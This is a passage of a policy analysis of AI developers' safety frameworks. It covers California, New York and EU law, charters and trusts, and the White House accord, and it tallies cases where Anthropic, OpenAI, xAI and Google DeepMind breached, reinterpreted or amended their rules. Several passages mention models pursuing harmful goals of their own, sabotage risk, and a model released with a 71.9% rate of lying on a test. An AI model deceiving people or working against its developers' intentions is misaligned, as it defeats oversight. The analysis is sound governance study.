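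California also protects employees who report their superiors, if their job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), the protection covers reports to the employer or to regulators about violations of the law or dangers to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer these employees an anonymous channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer or director accused in the report. Breaching a framework that the law covers is now illegal, which closes part of the gap in laws against retaliation. The California law would not protect a researcher who took the same concern to a journalist or, in most cases, to an outside evaluator such as METR.

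New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amended version in March 2026. The amended law closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A developer now faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a repeat violation, the latter equal to about 23 minutes of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace.

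New York may end up stricter in practice, because its law gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers. If it defined what a framework must contain, developers would be less able to avoid violations by writing vague commitments.

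The European Union has much larger penalties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Companies that sign the code agree to write a safety framework, decide before a release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and send any change in the framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

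The code is voluntary, but a company that leaves it still has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned a full year's revenue at its third-quarter pace, 3% would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The Commission can also intervene in the decision that a safety framework covers, by requiring a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But the developer still makes the first judgment about which risks are acceptable, and the Commission's powers are too new for anyone to know how often it will disagree.

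### Whether Congress will override the states

Congress could pass a law preempting the California and New York laws. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

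A Senate draft from September would also override state laws but replace them with something stronger. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Someone outside the company could then stop a release, which neither state law provides for. A federal law that only suspended the state rules would make the frameworks voluntary again, at least in the United States.

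Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won the midterm elections and will control both chambers of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the mixture of state laws to survive the election, but think a federal standard has become more likely.

### Charters, trusts and voting shares

A company can also restrict its board by putting a rule where the directors cannot change it alone, usually in the charter, the founding document that a corporation files with the state. In Delaware, the board has to propose a change to the charter and the shareholders have to approve it, while changing a code or safety framework usually takes at most a board vote. A developer could write a specific safety condition into its charter. Shareholders who wanted faster growth might still vote to remove it, but they would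 have to do so openly.

Anthropic and OpenAI have used their charters more generally, to make themselves public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects and a public benefit named in the charter. This lets a board delay a profitable model without shareholders accusing it of neglecting them, but seldom forces it to. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. Courts will accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

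A company can also give up its public benefit status easily. Once the board proposes the change, a majority of shareholder votes is normally enough to approve it. xAI dropped the status in 2024, and the public learned of this only when CNBC reported it more than a year later.

Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of its directors. According to Fortune's report on the company's October 2026 filing to go public, the trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly, so they should care less than investors do about the revenue from a release. They can replace directors who tolerate a breach of the framework, but they cannot veto a release and would have to act quickly to make a difference.

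The same filing describes a single share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on almost everything except the directors whom the Trust elects. They hold it through a joint company, and their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days. This arrangement could protect a costly promise from public shareholders who want more profit, but it also leaves those shareholders unable to force the founders to keep it. Since the chief executive is one of the founders, the share mostly protects the leadership's freedom to decide.

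OpenAI comes closest to having a body with authority over its board. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the company that develops and sells the models. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

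OpenAI accepted these terms in October 2025 so that the attorneys general of Delaware and California would let it restructure. The two officials had a say because state law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets. OpenAI therefore made its promises to officials who can take it to court, and few other developers have done the same.

Overlapping membership weakens the Foundation's check on the company's board. When OpenAI restructured, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not sit on the company's board. That is an improvement, but most of the people who can overrule the company's board may still be members of it.

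| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety condition in a charter | Shareholders, through a court | The board and a majority of shareholder votes |
| Public benefit status | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The board and a majority of shareholder votes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, by electing directors | Under the original 2023 design, a large majority of shareholders, even without the trustees' consent |
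| Anthropic founders' voting share | The founders | The founders, by leaving their joint company |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The committee, by halting a release | The Foundation, within the limits of its agreements with the states |
| OpenAI's agreements with two states | The attorneys general | OpenAI, if the attorney general concerned agrees |

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls on its models during training and release, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that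 receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

This resembles what Schuett and the participants in RAND's symposium recommended, and it includes the outside audit that California left out. An auditor who reports directly to independent directors can tell them what the chief executive would prefer to keep quiet. But the auditor only assesses whether the controls work, and the accord gives neither the auditor nor the committee a veto over a release.

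In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By then they also "aim" to hold a first committee meeting to review compliance. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

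Any of the six companies can withdraw from the accord without a legal penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company might hesitate to embarrass a president who can influence its government contracts and export licenses, but only while he cares about the accord. Companies can also stay in the accord and weaken it by choosing a lenient auditor or appointing agreeable directors to the committee. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace any director who objects. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, in which case companies could no longer choose to withdraw.

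## What AI developers did when their safety frameworks became costly

Before the accord of September 2026, sixteen AI companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. They joined between July 2023 and July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well the companies had kept their promises. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it met them. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

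The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple, which had signed last, scored 13%.

These scores measure disclosure, as the researchers acknowledge, so a company that kept a promise without publishing anything about it got no credit. That may partly explain the lowest result, an average of 17% for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Other scores are probably too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they don't generate any. All sixteen reported what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, the indicator that comes closest to measuring whether staff can hold back a product.

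Wang and colleagues did not try to measure how burdensome each promise was to keep. A harder test is what a developer does when its own framework gets in the way of something its leaders want. In the few public cases, developers plainly breached the framework, amended it, or reinterpreted a rule so that their actions complied.

### Anthropic's first lapses

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A year later it reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls, including tests that finished three days late. It had also replaced the tasks the policy named for testing whether a model could work on its own, without amending the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the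 policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for a three-day delay, but the missing techniques are more worrying because a test that does not bring out a model's full ability may fail to detect that it has crossed a threshold. Still, following these rules would mostly have taken staff time, and there is no sign that an executive decided to break them, so the lapses look like ordinary mistakes by a busy team with a new procedure.

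The company's response was less ordinary. It changed the policy to deal with three of the four shortfalls. The two lessons it drew were that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company should track compliance better.

Version 2.0 also widened an escape clause, whose history GovAI traces in a footnote. In 2023, Anthropic had allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate the risk. The change did Anthropic no harm at the time and attracted little attention, but it made the company's most burdensome promises depend on its competitors.

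### Stronger safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic's policy first required expensive measures in May 2025. Its third safety level, ASL-3, combined tighter security against theft with filters that block requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. On May 14, Anthropic amended the security standard. The old standard covered theft by insiders and explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. On May 22, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3.

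The timing suggests that Anthropic could not meet the old wording by the release date, or was unsure whether it could. If so, the amendment let it avoid a delay or a public breach. Outsiders cannot confirm this, and the old wording may simply have been unrealistic, since some engineers need access to the weights to do their jobs and perhaps no company can reliably stop a skilled one from stealing them. Even then, Anthropic corrected the rule only when it was about to apply, and the correction made it easier to satisfy.

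The rest of the episode reflects better on Anthropic, which adopted the safeguards without having established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for weapons. It could no longer rule this out, and its policy required it to treat such a model as if it had crossed. The filters use computing power and sometimes block a biologist's harmless question. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, has stressed how much work the ASL-3 protections took.

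This is the best evidence that a framework forced an AI company to make a sacrifice. The rule put the burden of proof on the company, so it had to be cautious when in doubt. The sacrifice was moderate, though, since Anthropic still released the model.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's next threshold concerned AI research. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. In the same statement, it admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". This time, despite its doubts, Anthropic chose the conclusion that did not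 require an affirmative case. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report covers some of what an affirmative case would.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the threshold with one that corresponded to the next level up in the old policy, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer promises to make an affirmative case when a model reaches the threshold. The company's new Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. The first concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this.

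The bigger change was that version 3.0 dropped the language presenting Anthropic's policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. That commitment had implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 also moved protection against theft by governments, which the old policy had treated as a future requirement, into the recommendations for the whole industry. The board still had the final say.

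One of the two main reasons Anthropic gave was competition. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

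The second reason was that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Karnofsky, who described an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" but did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls as a result. But people under pressure are poor judges of whether it affected them, and Anthropic had made a subjective call of this kind two weeks before it rewrote the policy.

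GovAI's researchers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, were at first rather negative about the new version of Anthropic's safety framework but became more positive as they studied it. Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because publishing a report that admits to unacceptable risk and going ahead anyway will not provoke the scrutiny, and perhaps regulation, that follows a broken promise to pause. They also feared that competitors would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They thought Anthropic could have bound itself in less burdensome ways, for example by requiring the board to approve every release above a certain level of capability.

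In Anthropic's favor, they pointed out that it had kept all of its existing safeguards and had promised to match a competitor's better ones if the cost was comparable. No other developer systematically explained its decisions to proceed, including decisions about models it used only internally. They also compared the new policy with the realistic alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its model added little to the risk, even if that was untrue.

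The comparison is fair, but it assumes that Anthropic would not have kept its promise to pause. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. Gallagher quotes two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because the investors who pay for training would not tolerate rules that reduce their returns. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic never paused under the promise during the 29 months it was in force.

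### Disputed releases at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Gallagher works with the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks how AI companies change and apply their safety policies. She favors stricter regulation, and the companies dispute much of her account. In each of her cases from three other developers, critics said the company had released a model without meeting its own rules.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. As Gallagher reads OpenAI's framework, that rating called for safeguards against the model itself acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that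 could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not think this model could, but said it had no robust way to test this. The critics Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz thought the wording was clear.

OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule. But it cannot show that the exemption applies if it cannot measure the ability in question. Anthropic responded to a similar doubt about Opus 4 by applying stronger safeguards, whereas OpenAI went ahead with the release.

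Google DeepMind's framework calls for new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. It scored 84.6% on an abstract reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests applied. Google later said that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If Google did run the further tests before releasing Deep Think, it may have followed its framework and only failed to tell the public. Holding Deep Think until the Gemini 3.1 Pro documentation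 was published would apparently have delayed it by about a week.

xAI's rule was more precise. In August 2025, the company published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they appear to believe. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models do, than in one that only chats. The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a rate of 49%. It may have made the model more honest, or may simply have trained it until it passed.

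xAI deserves some credit for choosing a number and publishing a result that exceeded it, since otherwise no one could have pointed out the breach. OpenAI's vaguer rule led only to an argument about what it meant. A developer that watched both disputes would have good reason to avoid numbers.

### The threshold for AI research

Version 3.0 was the first of five versions of Anthropic's policy in 2026. The next, in April, clarified what it means for AI to double the rate of progress. Anthropic said it had always meant progress in AI models' overall abilities, not its researchers' productivity.

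In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates very roughly that AI would have to speed up researchers' work about tenfold to double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. If the threshold had been a doubling of researchers' productivity, the company would probably have reached it much earlier. Anthropic had changed the policy again by the summer, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report.

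That report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw a private version, disagreed with how the public one presented the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that by METR's calculation the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

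Anthropic's assessment also appeared in the SEC filings for its share sale. As of October 26, the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On November 2, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and said Mythos 5.2 did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

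By then, others had reached a similar conclusion from evidence about the past. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, wrote on November 6 that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public therefore knows that the company has met the threshold but can check little of the evidence.

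It is also unclear who made the decision, though the policy leaves most such questions to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. The board could have questioned their judgment, but it is not fully independent of management. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as chair of the board.

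The November decision supports the argument that the old policy discouraged honesty. After dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic declared that it had met a major threshold based on what it expected, before it thought any current model had reached it. The policy change may not be the only reason, since Anthropic may also have feared that new shareholders would sue if it kept quiet. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached its Critical level is similar. Developers are evidently willing to declare that they have met a threshold when they can still decide what happens next.

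Anthropic will now do more monitoring, security research, tests of its models and reports on its progress. Under the old policy, it would probably have had to do much more. That policy's highest threshold for AI research was roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, at which point Anthropic would have had to pause unless its security could withstand a government's attempts to steal its models. It might have used the escape clause instead. The definitions have since changed, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that the February amendment removed the company's most demanding promise nine months before it would have applied.

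### A delayed model and a restricted one

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. Its CEO, Amodei (2026), described the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also proposed federal legislation to control the pace of AI development. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary.

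*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company would try waiting 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay halves the lead. The delay is probably the largest sacrifice any developer has publicly accepted for safety, although outsiders do not know whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train on time.

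The framework did not require the delay, since it does not call for a pause at the threshold for AI research. Amodei described the company's actions as "voluntary and unilateral". He had argued for slowing down well before the threshold decision. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up.

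The framework may still have contributed, though the simplest explanation is that the company's leaders acted because they were worried. The company's plans for this threshold include better security, and the staff who measured the acceleration for its Risk Reports gave Amodei some of his reasons for concern. In October, the company's safety roadmap included a plan for a framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

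Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would slow its progress only if the whole industry did. A month later, the company had begun to slow down alone, which surprised some people who had read its documents closely. Its chief executive had suggested in February that slowing down alone was impossible. Leaders can therefore be more cautious than their rules require, but they can also end a voluntary delay whenever they like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that it sometimes has little choice because of outside forces.

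Anthropic also gave up some sales by restricting a release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos.

The framework can explain the restrictions in biology but not those in cybersecurity. Anthropic has unconditionally promised to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, so it could not have sold the model to everyone without safeguards in biology. But GovAI points out that version 3.0 removed all references to cyberattacks. The restrictions in cybersecurity must have another source, such as the leaders' own judgment, fear of lawsuits or the wish to avoid helping someone hack a customer.

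### Counting breaches, reinterpretations and amendments

The count should also include a case from August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the AI filters that look for dangerous requests, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. According to a cybersecurity commentator's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". Anthropic had promised to maintain these protections, so the gap probably broke that promise.

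| Developer and date | Rule | Cost of keeping it | Who decided | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Schedule and methods for tests | Small | Probably testing staff | Reported four lapses and changed three of the rules | Three breaches, one reinterpretation |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Loosen safeguards only in an extreme emergency | None yet | The board | Made competitors' conduct a sufficient reason | Amendment |
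| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protect models from most insiders | Possibly a delayed release | The board | Excluded more insiders eight days before the release | Amendment |
| xAI, August 2025 | No release above a 50% rate of lying | One coding model | Not public | Released a model at 71.9% | Breach |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Safeguards against a misaligned model | More safeguards or a delay | The chief executive or a designee | Decided that the rule did not apply | Reinterpretation |
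| Google DeepMind, February 2026 | New tests after a large improvement | Perhaps a week | Not public | Said the older tests applied | Reinterpretation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Falling behind competitors | The board | Dropped the promise | Amendment |
| Anthropic, disclosed August 2026 | Maintain filters against weapons requests | Small | Probably nobody | Found an eleven-month gap | Breach |

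The table lists five breaches, three reinterpretations and three amendments. Anthropic amended its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, but the table includes only the versions that clearly loosened a rule. It leaves out the April 2026 definition of AI progress because the company said this did not significantly change the policy.

Some of the labels are debatable. xAI would presumably call its case a reinterpretation, and OpenAI's critics would call OpenAI's case a breach. Changing either label would not alter the main pattern. Four of the five breaches were of rules that Anthropic could have kept with little sacrifice, and nobody seems to have broken them on purpose. When following a rule would have put a release or the company's position in the race at risk, developers usually reinterpreted or amended the rule. The evidence on Section 406 suggested this would happen,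 because companies there also rarely announced an exception. xAI came closest to announcing one, by publishing the score along with its reason for ignoring the limit.

The count cannot show which developer is most reliable. Eight of the eleven entries are Anthropic's, largely because it publishes its old policies, describes its amendments and reports some of its own lapses. A company that did none of this would have no entries. The other three entries come from one watchdog group, which can only examine what the companies release.

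The cases also cannot show how often frameworks work. If an engineer points out that a plan would break the framework and her manager drops the plan, outsiders will probably never hear about it. Nobody knows how many releases developers have delayed or redesigned in this way, so the eleven failures cannot be compared with the number of successes. A few cases can only rule out the extreme views. The safeguards on Claude Opus 4 are hard to reconcile with the view that frameworks have no effect on leaders, and the end of the promise to pause refutes the view that leaders cannot escape them.

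Mowshowitz's prediction in *Anthropic Risk Report* fits most of this record. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but has not technically crossed a threshold, he expects the developer to act as if it had. He would prefer developers to honor their thresholds even when they think a case should not count. If he is right, a framework restrains leaders mainly when they already see the danger.
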